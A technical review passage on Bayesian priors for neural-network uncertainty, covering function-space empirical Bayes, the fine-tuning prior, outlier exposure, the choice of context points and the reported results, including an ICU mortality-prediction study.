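*BayesAdapter* (Deng and Zhu, 2022; first released in 2020) applies variational inference to pretrained networks, but does not specify uncertainty on particular inputs. It approximates the posterior with a Gaussian that has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $e^{\psi}$ for each weight, starts the means at the pretrained weights, and maximises the ELBO for a few passes over the data. The prior is the zero-mean Gaussian corresponding to weight decay, with variance $\sigma_0^2$.

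With $n$ training examples and $\lambda = 1/(\sigma_0^2 n)$, the prior contributes these gradients for each weight:

$$-\lambda\mu \quad\text{for the mean}, \qquad -\lambda e^{2\psi} + \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{for the log standard deviation.}$$

The first term is ordinary weight decay. The second term is zero when the variance $e^{2\psi}$ equals the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, so the variance of a weight that has no effect on the training loss drifts to $\sigma_0^2$. Weights that matter for the training data keep a small variance. Predictions on an unfamiliar input become uncertain only if the high-variance weights affect the output for that input.

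Deng and Zhu justify their starting point by noting that ordinary training with weight decay already finds a peak of the posterior. This holds if the network continues training on the same dataset. On a new dataset, the pretrained weights are only an initialisation, and the zero-mean prior still pulls them towards zero.

### Distributions over functions

Another approach applies the prior to the network's outputs. A distribution over weights implies a distribution over functions, because each draw of the weights gives a different function. The ELBO then becomes

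$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(f)\,\Vert\,p(f)\bigr),$$

where $q(f)$ and $p(f)$ are distributions over whole functions. Sun and colleagues proposed this objective in 2019. They showed that the divergence equals the largest divergence that any finite set of inputs can reveal when one compares only the outputs on that set.

Burt and colleagues objected in 2020 that this divergence is generally ill-defined when $q$ is a neural network and $p$ is a Gaussian process, the combination Sun and colleagues had in mind. (A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.) For example, let $f(x) = ax$ with one random weight $a$. The outputs at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ form the point $(a, 2a)$, which always lies on the same line in the plane. A Gaussian process that spreads its density over the whole plane gives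 that line probability zero, so the divergence is infinite whatever the distribution of $a$. The same problem arises for a large network when there are more outputs to compare than weights.

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids an infinite divergence by using the same network to define both distributions over functions, with different distributions over its weights. In the small example, both distributions over functions then lie on the same line. The divergence between them cannot exceed the divergence between the two weight distributions, which is finite if those are ordinary Gaussians.

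Computing it still requires two approximations. The first replaces the network with a linear function of its weights near their mean $m$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;m) + J(x;m)(\theta - m),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance $S$, the outputs at a set of inputs are then Gaussian with covariance $JSJ^\top$, and the divergence has a closed form. The second approximation replaces the search over all finite sets of inputs with a few sets of context points drawn at random, from which the program takes the largest divergence. This estimate is crude, since a handful of samples will usually miss the worst case. The derivatives are also expensive, and Hao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors*, add that the linear approximation can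 introduce large errors and make training unstable.

### Function-space empirical Bayes

In *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, Rudner and colleagues kept the context points but dropped the divergence between functions. Their method, function-space empirical Bayes, uses a prior over weights, so Burt and colleagues' objection does not apply. "Empirical Bayes" means that data shape the prior. Here, the context points and, if available, a pretrained network shape it.

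The construction begins with an auxiliary inference problem. Take $M$ context points $\hat x$, attach labels $\hat y$ to them, and apply Bayes' theorem with an initial prior $p(\theta)$:

$$\hat p(\theta \mid \hat y, \hat x) \propto p(\theta)\,\hat p(\hat y \mid \hat x, \theta).$$

The posterior of this auxiliary problem becomes the prior for the real one. The designer chooses the likelihood and the labels $\hat y$, which are not observed data, so that this prior favours the desired behaviour.

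To build the likelihood, Rudner and colleagues start from a simple linear model on frozen features. Let $h$ be the $M \times d$ matrix whose rows are the pretrained network's feature vectors for the context points, computed with frozen weights $\phi_0$. (Without a pretrained network, randomly initialised weights supply the features.) For each class $k$, the linear model produces one output per context point:

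$$Z_k = h\Psi_k + \varepsilon, \qquad \Psi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \tau_f^{-1} I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \tau_f^{-1} I).$$

The random head weights $\Psi_k$ contribute covariance $\tau_f^{-1} h h^\top$ and the noise contributes $\tau_f^{-1} I$, so

$$Z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \tau_f^{-1}\mathbf{K}), \qquad \mathbf{K} = h h^\top + I.$$

$\mathbf{K}$ is an $M \times M$ matrix, distinct from $K$, the number of classes. The entry of $\mathbf{K}$ for two context points is large when their features are similar, because the same random head weights produce both outputs.

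The next step uses this distribution to judge the network being trained. Write $f_k$ for the network's $M$ logits for class $k$ on the context points. The auxiliary likelihood is a Gaussian centred on those logits, evaluated at labels that are all zero:

$$\hat p(\hat y_k = 0 \mid \hat x, \theta) = \mathcal{N}(0;\, f_k,\, \tau_f^{-1}\mathbf{K}).$$

A Gaussian density depends only on the difference between the point and the mean, so this equals $\mathcal{N}(f_k;\, 0,\, \tau_f^{-1}\mathbf{K})$. The likelihood of the zero labels is therefore the density of the network's logits under the linear model.

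Multiplying over the classes, taking $p(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(0, \tau_\theta^{-1} I)$ and dropping constants gives the log-prior:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta, \hat x) = -\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} f_k \;-\; \frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term penalises the logits on the context points by their squared Mahalanobis distance from zero, which takes the covariance into account. The second term is weight decay.

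The labels are target logits rather than classes. If all $K$ logits are zero, the softmax gives every class probability $1/K$, which is the prediction with the highest possible entropy. In regression on normalised data, zero is the mean of the training outputs, so the zero target encourages the model to predict the average. The penalty does not measure uncertainty exactly, because logits of 3 for every class also give a uniform prediction but are still penalised. The network can avoid this penalty without changing its predictions by shifting all the logits down by 3.

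### What the covariance does

Suppose there are two context points, each with a single feature equal to 1. Then

$$\mathbf{K} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{K}^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For one class, and without the factor $\tau_f/2$, the penalty is $8/3$ if the network gives the two points logits of $(2, 2)$ and 8 if it gives them $(2, -2)$. Replacing $\mathbf{K}$ with the identity matrix makes the penalty 8 in both cases, because the logits are equally far from zero. The penalties differ under $\mathbf{K}$ because the pretrained network gives both inputs the same features, so the linear model can produce equal outputs through its head weights but opposite outputs only through noise. The covariance thus adds a preference for smoothness, meaning similar predictions for similar inputs.

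The preference for smoothness can weaken the preference for uncertainty. If $M$ context points all have the feature 1 and the logit $c$, the penalty is $Mc^2/(M+1)$, which never exceeds $c^2$. For 100 such points at a logit of 2, the penalty is 3.96, compared with 400 under the identity matrix. A small penalty is reasonable if the points are near-duplicates that carry little separate information. But a bird classifier that confidently labels every picture of a car as the same species is also consistent across similar inputs, so it too receives a relatively small penalty under this covariance.

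The penalties also depend on the scale of the features. If both points have the feature 10 instead of 1, the penalty on $(2, 2)$ falls to $8/201$, or about 0.04, while the penalty on $(2, -2)$ stays at 8. Raising $\tau_f$ does not change their ratio, because it multiplies both penalties. Multiplying $\tau_f$ by 67 would bring the first penalty back to $8/3$ but raise the second to 536. A later version of the prior solves this problem by giving the two parts of the covariance separate scales.

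### The training objective

With a fixed set of context points, the MAP estimate maximises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) + \mathcal{J}(\theta, \hat x).$$

A fixed set covers little of the input space, so Rudner and colleagues also derive a variational objective in which the context points come from a distribution $p(\hat x)$, in practice a large pool of images. They approximate the posterior by $q = \mathcal{N}(\theta, \sigma^2 I)$, with a learnable mean $\theta$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The ELBO, averaged over context sets, is

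$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta')\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\hat x)}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta')\,\Vert\,\hat p(\theta' \mid \hat y, \hat x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The divergence has two parts. One is the negative entropy of $q$, which is constant because $\sigma^2$ is fixed. The other is the average of minus the log-prior over draws from $q$, which is $-\mathcal{J}$ up to a constant. The objective therefore reduces to the expected log-likelihood plus the average of $\mathcal{J}$ over random weights and random context sets. Rudner and colleagues use one sample of each per step:

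```
theta : weights being trained      phi0 : frozen pretrained weights
B     : minibatch size             N    : number of training examples

1. Draw a minibatch (x, y) and M context inputs c, without labels.
2. H    = features(c; phi0)                  # M x d, no gradient
   Kmat = H H^T + I                          # M x M
3. w    = theta + sigma * standard normal noise
4. fit  = -(N/B) * sum of log p(y_i | x_i, w)
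5. F    = logits(c; w)                       # one column F_k per class
   out  = (tau_f/2) * sum over k of F_k^T Kmat^-1 F_k
   size = (tau_theta/2) * ||w||^2
6. Take a gradient step on theta to reduce fit + out + size.
```

The matrix is small, since Rudner and colleagues tried context batches of 32 to 128 inputs, and inverting it takes little time. Most of the extra time goes to running the context points through two networks, the frozen one and the one in training. The paper describes the overhead as minimal, but with an 18-layer network, a training step took 137 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 55 for weight decay alone. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the figures were 129 and 40. Function-space variational inference, the method's predecessor, took 389 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 319 on Fashion-MNIST, so the new method is fast mainly in comparison with that.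 Prediction takes as long as it does for an ordinary network.

The researcher still has to set $\tau_f$. Rudner and colleagues searched values of its inverse from $10^{-7}$ to 50,000, a range of almost twelve orders of magnitude.

### A prior for fine-tuning

Function-space empirical Bayes can start from a pretrained network, but its weight penalty still pulls every weight towards zero. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) design a prior specifically for fine-tuning. They describe the prior as data-driven, derive a tractable variational objective for it, and apply it to image and text classification.

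Rudner and colleagues presented an earlier version at a 2024 workshop. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) adapts the method to hospital records and chest X-rays, and reproduces the workshop version's derivation in an appendix. The details below come from that derivation.

It replaces the zero labels with a yes-or-no event, $\check z = 1$, meaning that a given set of weights achieves reliable uncertainty. The designer chooses a cost $c(\hat x, \theta) \geq 0$ and defines the probability of the event as

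$$p(\check z = 1 \mid \theta) = \exp\bigl(-\mathbb{E}_{p(\hat x)}[c(\hat x, \theta)]\bigr).$$

A cost of zero gives probability 1, and the probability shrinks as the cost grows. Conditioning an initial prior on the event gives the uncertainty-aware prior:

$$p(\theta \mid \check z = 1) = \frac{p(\check z = 1 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\check z = 1)}.$$

The cost is again a squared Mahalanobis distance of the logits from zero, now with two adjustable scales in the covariance:

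$$c(\hat x, \theta) = \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k^\top C^{-1} f_k, \qquad C = s_1 h h^\top + s_2 I.$$

With $\tau = s_1 = s_2 = 1$, the event in the earlier example has probability $e^{-8/3} \approx 0.07$ for the logits $(2, 2)$ and $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$ for $(2, -2)$. If two sets of weights are otherwise equally likely, the prior favours the one with consistent logits by a factor of about 200.

The initial prior is the one behind L2-SP, with one Gaussian for the backbone weights $\theta_h$ and another for the head weights $\theta_L$. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with a learnable mean and variance for every weight. The final objective is

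$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)] - \text{KL}(q(\theta_h)\,\Vert\,p(\theta_h)) - \text{KL}(q(\theta_L)\,\Vert\,p(\theta_L)) - \mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\hat x)}[c(\hat x, \theta)].$$

The two priors differ in these respects:

| | Function-space empirical Bayes | Fine-tuning prior |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on context points | Gaussian likelihood of zero logits | Probability of an event, defined by a cost |
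| Covariance | $hh^\top + I$ | $s_1 hh^\top + s_2 I$ |
| Centre for backbone weights | Zero | Pretrained values |
| Centre for head weights | Zero | Zero, with a separate variance |
| Posterior variance | Fixed and tiny | Learned for each weight |

When the cost function is a Mahalanobis distance, replacing the likelihood with an event barely changes the training penalty, because both versions average the same kind of term over context sets. The event version is more general, since any non-negative cost function defines a valid prior.

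L2-SP alone does not stop the head from giving confident answers on unfamiliar inputs. The loss term on the context points depends on both the head and the backbone, so it directly penalises an overconfident head.

The separate scales compensate for large features. With two features of 10, setting $s_1 = 0.01$ and $s_2 = 1$ restores the matrix from the small example exactly. In the hospital study, Lechuga López and colleagues tried covariance scales of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, all of which reduce the influence of the features. Hao and colleagues also use two separate variances. They take the features from a large frozen vision-language model because a good feature extractor for a specialised task may not exist.

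The objective omits $\log p(\check z = 1)$, which is hard to compute. This does not affect the training of the weights, because the omitted term does not depend on them. But the term does depend on $\tau$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, so the training objective cannot be used to choose those settings. For example, setting $\tau = 0$ would always appear to be an improvement, because it removes a penalty that is never negative. The settings must be chosen using validation data instead, which requires a much larger search than L2-SP does. Lechuga López and colleagues list candidate values for five settings of the prior, which allow 324 combinations.

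Lopez, Rudner and Shamout (2023) took an earlier, intermediate step in *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*. They objected that function-space empirical Bayes fixes the mean and variance of the linear model's weights, while the network that makes the predictions never uses those values. They considered this poorly suited to producing high predictive uncertainty on the context points. They therefore used the same mean and variance for the network's own final layer, gave both a prior, and inferred them from the data.

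*Mind the GAP*, a 2024 paper by Rudner, Zhang, Wilson and Kempe, applies a prior from the same family to subpopulation shift, in which the groups that make up the data change in proportion. For example, a skin-lesion classifier trained mostly on patients with light skin might be used in a clinic where most patients have dark skin. The group-aware prior favours weights that perform well across the groups, using a small set of context examples that need real labels and known group membership. It is designed to produce accuracy on rare groups instead of uncertainty.

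### How Bayesian the method is

Function-space empirical Bayes uses Bayes' theorem to construct its penalty, but it does little Bayesian inference afterwards. Rudner and colleagues suggest a fixed posterior variance such as $10^{-20}$, or a standard deviation of $10^{-10}$. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 0.01 are about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ apart, so adding this noise to a weight of 0.01 almost always leaves the weight unchanged. The variational objective is then in effect the MAP objective with a new random batch of context points at each step.

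Rudner and colleagues call the networks they evaluate deterministic and state that they are not proposing a new method of approximate inference. Users would gain nothing by averaging over posterior draws, because all the draws make the same predictions. The model's predictive entropy may rise on unfamiliar inputs, but no one can split it into label noise and uncertainty about the parameters.

The fine-tuning prior's learned variances make that split possible, but the cost on context points distorts it. Averaged over draws of the weights, the cost for one class is

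$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[f_k^\top C^{-1} f_k\bigr] = m_k^\top C^{-1} m_k + \text{tr}\bigl(C^{-1}V_k\bigr),$$

where $m_k$ and $V_k$ are the mean and covariance of the logits across draws, and the factor $\tau$ is left out. The second term penalises disagreement between the draws. Suppose that, on one context point in a two-class problem, half the draws predict 99:1 and the other half 1:99. The average prediction is 50:50, with logits of about 2.3 and −2.3 in each draw. With $C = 1$, the cost is 10.6. If every draw predicts 50:50 with zero logits, the average prediction is the same and the cost is zero.

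The prior therefore favours weights that all give the same uncertain answer. In the usual Bayesian account, different draws of the weights should disagree on an input from an unknown class, because the data do not determine their outputs there. Here, the uncertainty looks like label noise. Predictive entropy still works as a warning, and Lechuga López and colleagues use it to decide which predictions to defer. However, a score based on disagreement between draws could miss the inputs that the prior was designed to flag.

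Function-space variational inference rewards disagreement up to the level that the prior specifies, whereas in the fine-tuning prior only the divergence over weights pushes the variances up. For a single output with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ under the approximate posterior, and a standard Gaussian prior on the output, the function-space divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(s^2 + m^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. This is lowest at $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$ and grows without limit as $s^2$ approaches zero.

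Learned variances also bring back the imbalance that Harvey and colleagues found in the ordinary ELBO, where the divergence over millions of weights dominated the fit to a thousand examples. A narrow prior on the backbone limits the noise in the sampled weights, but it also limits how far those weights can move to fit the new task. Hao and colleagues avoid learning a variance for each weight by using Monte Carlo dropout as the approximate posterior.

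### Comparison with outlier exposure

A designer can also penalise confidence on unfamiliar inputs without mentioning a prior. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains a classifier on its usual data and adds a penalty on a second set of inputs, the outliers. For an outlier with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and mean logit $\bar z$, the penalty is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction:

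$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} - \bar z.$$

It is lowest when all the classes have equal probability. When the logits are close together, a second-order expansion gives

$$\log K + \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k - \bar z)^2.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the function-space penalty with the covariance replaced by the identity and the logits measured from their mean. Near a uniform prediction, the two methods therefore differ only in how the function-space penalty links context points through its covariance.

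Outlier exposure and its quadratic approximation, the Mahalanobis penalty, diverge for confident predictions. For two classes with logits $a$ and $-a$, outlier exposure adds 0.120 above its minimum at $a = 0.5$, and the Mahalanobis penalty adds 0.125. At $a = 5$, they add 4.3 and 12.5. For large logits, outlier exposure's cross-entropy grows linearly while the Mahalanobis penalty grows quadratically, so the Mahalanobis penalty reduces confidence more strongly where predictions are most confident. This helps if the context points are unfamiliar. If some of them belong to the training classes, the penalty also discourages correct confident answers more strongly.

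Rudner and colleagues give several reasons for deriving the penalty from a probabilistic model. The derivation combines preferences about weights and outputs in one prior, and the weight part keeps the regularisation that already helps networks generalise. The linear model supplies a covariance that favours similar outputs for similar inputs, which a penalty applied to each outlier separately does not. The prior also works with any method of approximate inference, as the move from a nearly fixed posterior to learned variances shows. Starting from outlier exposure would mean adding each of these parts by hand.

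Bayes' theorem determines how to combine a given prior with the data, but it leaves the most consequential choices to the designer, who has to tune the strength of the penalty on validation data and choose the context points. Outlier exposure requires the same two choices. The 2023 experiments compare function-space empirical Bayes with weight decay and function-space variational inference, but not with outlier exposure, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the covariance and how much from penalising confidence on well-chosen extra inputs. A direct test would use the same context points for both penalties and tune each one equally carefully.

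## Choosing the context points, and what the tests found

A prior on context points penalises confidence only at the points the designer supplies. The choice of points strongly affects whether that low confidence extends to unfamiliar inputs once the network is in use. Researchers have tried related datasets, corrupted copies of the training data, unusual training examples and images made by a generative model as context points.

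### Points too near and too far

Consider a two-class model with two features and a single logit, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which gives the first class probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training examples of that class lie at $(1, 0)$, and training has raised $w_1$ to 4. In use, the model receives an input from an unknown class at $(0.8, 0.8)$. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of $0.1z^2$ at one context point. The effect depends on where the point lies:

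| Context point | Confidence on the training class | Confidence on the unknown input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The point $(0, 1)$ is too far from the training data. Its logit is $w_2$, so setting $w_2 = 0$ removes the penalty and leaves the model's confidence everywhere else unchanged. The point $(1, 0)$ is too near, because it coincides with the training examples. The model can reduce the penalty there only by shrinking $w_1$. With one training example and one context point, the best value of $w_1$ is about 1.18, which lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs almost equally.

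The point $(1, 1)$ works because it has one feature that the training data share, which would otherwise make the model confident there, and one that they lack. Setting $w_2 = -4$ makes the second feature lower the model's confidence without affecting its predictions on the training data. In a real network, nobody can tell by inspection which inputs combine features in this way, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

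### A related dataset

Rudner and colleagues tested function-space empirical Bayes, the 2023 version of the prior, mainly with context points from a dataset related to the training data. They trained an 18-layer network from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, with context points from KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters in the same small greyscale format. They trained another on CIFAR-10, with context points from CIFAR-100. They compared the method with two baselines, weight decay alone and function-space variational inference.

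They measured detection by using predictive entropy to separate test images from images of an unfamiliar dataset. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training set and method | Selective prediction area (%) | NLL | ECE (%) | Detection AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: weight decay | 98.9 | 0.26 | 3.6 | 94.9 |
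| Fashion-MNIST: function-space variational inference | 98.4 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 98.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: function-space empirical Bayes | 98.8 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10: weight decay | 99.3 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10: function-space variational inference | 98.0 | 0.31 | 4.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10: function-space empirical Bayes | 99.4 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 99.4 |

Detection improved the most. Selective prediction hardly changed, because weight decay already ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as possible on these easy datasets.

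The detection score of 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment does not show whether the classifier would flag something unlike handwriting. The paper's text names KMNIST as the unfamiliar dataset, in which case Rudner and colleagues tested the classifier on the same collection that supplied its context points. The caption of the results table instead names MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but those images also resemble the context points, since both show pale handwritten strokes on a dark background.

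The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because the low confidence carried over to a different kind of image. CIFAR-100 contains animals, plants, vehicles and household objects, but has no class of house numbers.

Rudner and colleagues also replaced the related dataset with unaltered training images, and then with corrupted copies of the training images:

| Context points | Fashion-MNIST ECE (%) | Fashion-MNIST AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 AUROC (%) |
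|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay) | 3.6 | 94.9 | 3.0 | 93.0 |
| Training images | 4.2 | 97.6 | 1.7 | 92.1 |
| Corrupted training images | 4.1 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 99.9 |
| Related dataset | 1.8 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 99.4 |

On CIFAR-10, unaltered training images improved calibration but not detection, roughly as expected from the point $(1, 0)$. Corrupted copies of those images gave the best detection, so a designer may not need an outside dataset. But on Fashion-MNIST, corrupting the images made almost no difference.

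Using KMNIST for the context points appears to cut ECE on Fashion-MNIST by more than half, to 1.8%, but part of that drop is probably due to another setting that differed between the runs. When Rudner and colleagues varied the number of context points per training step in the same paper, ECE was 4.1% or 4.2% at every setting, which is worse than weight decay. With three quarters of the training data, it was 4.4%, against 4.2% for weight decay. The calibration gain on CIFAR-10 is steadier, with ECE between 1.4% and 2.1% for every choice of context points and every batch size.

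The prior helped more when labelled data were scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, it raised accuracy from the weight-decay baseline's 72.7% to 78.3%, lowered ECE from 19.7% to 11.1% and raised detection AUROC from 66.2% to 95.9%. But the network trained with the prior also saw unlabelled CIFAR-100 photographs as context points, and the baseline did not. The CIFAR-100 training set has 50,000 photographs, ten times the number of labelled images in this experiment. With half or three quarters of the CIFAR-10 training set, the prior still improved ECE and detection, but accuracy was half a percentage point lower than with weight decay.

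Results under covariate shift were mixed. On CIFAR-10.1, the newer set of photographs in the same ten classes, the prior lowered ECE from 7.6% to 4.0% but also lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 86.8%, and NLL was 0.49 with both methods. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the two methods had similar accuracy, and the prior gave better selective prediction for many kinds of corruption.

Averaging several networks trained with the prior brought little benefit. On CIFAR-10, a single network with the prior reached a detection AUROC of 99.4%, and an ensemble of such networks reached 99.1%. An ensemble trained with weight decay reached 95.7%. Rudner and colleagues suspect that the prior makes the networks too similar for averaging to help much.

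### Fine-tuned networks

All of those networks started from random weights. To test fine-tuning, Rudner and colleagues took an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10. Weight decay and the prior gave the same accuracy (96.2%) and selective prediction area (99.6%). Compared with weight decay, the prior reduced ECE from 3.2% to 1.3% and NLL from 0.13 to 0.11, and raised detection AUROC from 96.3% to 98.9%.

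Pretraining accounts for part of the improvement in detection over the earlier experiments. With weight decay alone, AUROC rose from 93.0% for the network trained from scratch to 96.3% for the pretrained one, which left less room for the prior to improve it. The paper does not name the context points or the unfamiliar images for this experiment, but they are presumably CIFAR-100 and SVHN again. The high accuracy suggests that Rudner and colleagues used the full training set of 50,000 images, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about fine-tuning on small datasets.

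They then fine-tuned a 50-layer ImageNet network on three more specialised datasets: retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease (APTOS), skin images labelled for melanoma, and photographs of diseased cassava leaves.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy (%) | Selective prediction area (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs: weight decay | 83.7 | 93.7 | 0.83 | 12.8 |
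| Retinal photographs: prior | 83.2 | 94.2 | 0.78 | 11.3 |
| Melanoma: weight decay | 98.2 | 99.7 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| Melanoma: prior | 98.6 | 99.8 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Cassava leaves: weight decay | 86.5 | 95.6 | 0.80 | 10.9 |
| Cassava leaves: prior | 86.5 | 96.5 | 0.64 | 9.0 |

NLL, ECE and selective prediction improved modestly on all three. The prior reduced calibration error by 11% to 17%, compared with 59% on CIFAR-10, and the retinal and leaf classifiers were still badly calibrated. The paper gives no standard errors or detection scores for these results. It also does not state which context points it used, so it is hard to tell whether the prior is less effective on specialised images or the context points suited them poorly.

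Rudner and colleagues' 2025 paper on the fine-tuning prior extends the tests to language. Its abstract reports significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and semantic shift detection on both image and text classification, but gives no figures. The paper's prior takes its context points from a larger collection of inputs chosen for the domain and task, so a text classifier needs other texts.

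### Corrupted records and mismatched pairs

Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) built every context point from the training data, so they needed no second dataset. Their paper, *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Deterioration Risk Prediction with Multimodal Data*, is the hospital study that supplied the derivation of the fine-tuning prior. Their method, MedCertAIn, estimates whether a patient who has spent 48 hours in intensive care will die in hospital.

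Each example pairs a time series of clinical measurements with a chest X-ray. The study used 6,215 pairs from the public MIMIC databases, with 4,485 for training, 488 for validation and 1,242 for testing. The underlying network, MedFuse, processes the time series with a recurrent network and the X-ray with a 34-layer image network, then joins the two sets of features to produce one logit.

The training objective is the same as for the fine-tuning prior and has three terms. The first rewards fit to the labelled patients, the second penalises the approximate posterior's divergence from the initial prior, and the third penalises logits on the context points that are far from zero. A logit of zero corresponds to a 50% risk of death. Each training step uses a batch of labelled patients and 16 or 32 context points.

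Of the 5,347 examples in the context set, 4,485 are corrupted copies of the training pairs. Lechuga López and colleagues corrupted the time series by dropping the beginning, adding random noise and reversing the time order. They altered the X-rays in seven common ways, including cropping, blurring, flipping and inverting the brightness.

The other 862 examples are real patients whose records and X-rays seem not to match. To find them, the team trained a separate model, without outcome labels, to give the record and the X-ray of the same patient similar feature vectors. They selected the patients whose vectors had a similarity below a cutoff, set between one and two standard deviations below the average. They assumed a patient is harder to assess when the two sources conflict. These patients also remain in the labelled training set, so the objective rewards the correct answer on them while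 penalising confidence in it.

The study scored each model by AUROC, here the probability that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived. It also reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more on how many of the patients ranked at high risk died. For the selective version of each score, the study removed the most uncertain patients in proportions from 0% to 99% of all patients, recomputed the score each time and averaged the results.

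| Model or context points | AUROC | AUPRC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.466 | 0.659 | 0.203 |
| DrFuse | 0.817 | 0.472 | 0.785 | 0.437 |
| Bayesian, standard Gaussian prior | 0.820 | 0.485 | 0.711 | 0.357 |
| Mismatched pairs only | 0.821 | 0.470 | 0.749 | 0.423 |
| Hardest fifth of training patients | 0.821 | 0.477 | 0.790 | 0.502 |
| Corrupted copies only | 0.832 | 0.494 | 0.841 | 0.579 |
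| Corrupted copies and mismatched pairs | 0.835 | 0.498 | 0.857 | 0.599 |

MedCertAIn, in the last row, scores slightly better on the ordinary measures and much better on the selective ones. Its selective AUROC is 30% higher than MedFuse's, and its selective AUPRC is almost three times as high. The Bayesian model with a standard prior is a fairer baseline, because it also started from trained MedFuse checkpoints and learned a distribution over weights. The context points added 0.146 to that model's selective AUROC.

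Corrupted copies on their own account for 0.130 of that gain. The mismatched pairs contribute less, possibly because there are only a fifth as many of them. But the fifth of training patients with the highest loss did better as context points than the mismatched pairs, although the two sets are about the same size. The model's own errors therefore seem to be a better guide to useful context points than mismatch between record and X-ray. Training directly on those high-loss patients gave an AUROC of 0.233, which is far below chance and means the model mostly ranked survivors as being at higher risk of death than patients who died.

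MedFuse has an AUROC of 0.819 on all patients but a selective AUROC of only 0.659, so its ranking got worse as the cases it was least certain about were removed. This can happen when deaths are rare. A model that seldom predicts a risk above 50% is most uncertain about the patients with the highest predicted risk. Removing them leaves the patients with low predicted risk, and any deaths in that group are ones the model failed to predict.

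A constant shift in the logits can change this score without improving the model. Suppose four patients have predicted risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, and the second and fourth die. The AUROC is 0.75. Removing the most uncertain patient, the one at 0.45, lowers it to 0.5. Adding 2.6 to every logit changes the risks to 0.22, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.92. The order of the patients is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the most uncertain patient is now the one at 0.41, and removing that patient raises the AUROC to 1.

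The prior could produce such a shift. It pulls predictions on corrupted records towards a 50% risk, although most patients survive, and this may also raise the predicted risks of real patients with similar records. The ordinary AUROC improved a little, so a shift cannot explain all of the improvement. But Lechuga López and colleagues found similar calibration across the models, and DrFuse, an existing network that combines the two sources differently, reached a selective AUROC of 0.785 without Bayesian inference or context points. A simple check would be to add a constant, chosen on the validation patients, to MedFuse's logits and recompute the selective scores.

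The gains also came mostly from the clinical measurements. With only the time series as input and corrupted copies as context points, selective AUROC rose from 0.670 for MedFuse to 0.807. With only X-rays, it went from 0.569 to 0.567, and selective AUPRC fell from 0.167 to 0.146. The seven image alterations thus did not improve selective prediction when the model had only images, perhaps because the X-rays contain little information about mortality.

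Selective AUROC improved for both sexes and all three age bands. Among the age bands, patients over 60 had the largest gain (0.631 to 0.863), and the gains for men and women were about as large. However, ordinary AUPRC fell in every age band, for example from 0.545 to 0.485 among patients aged 45 to 60.

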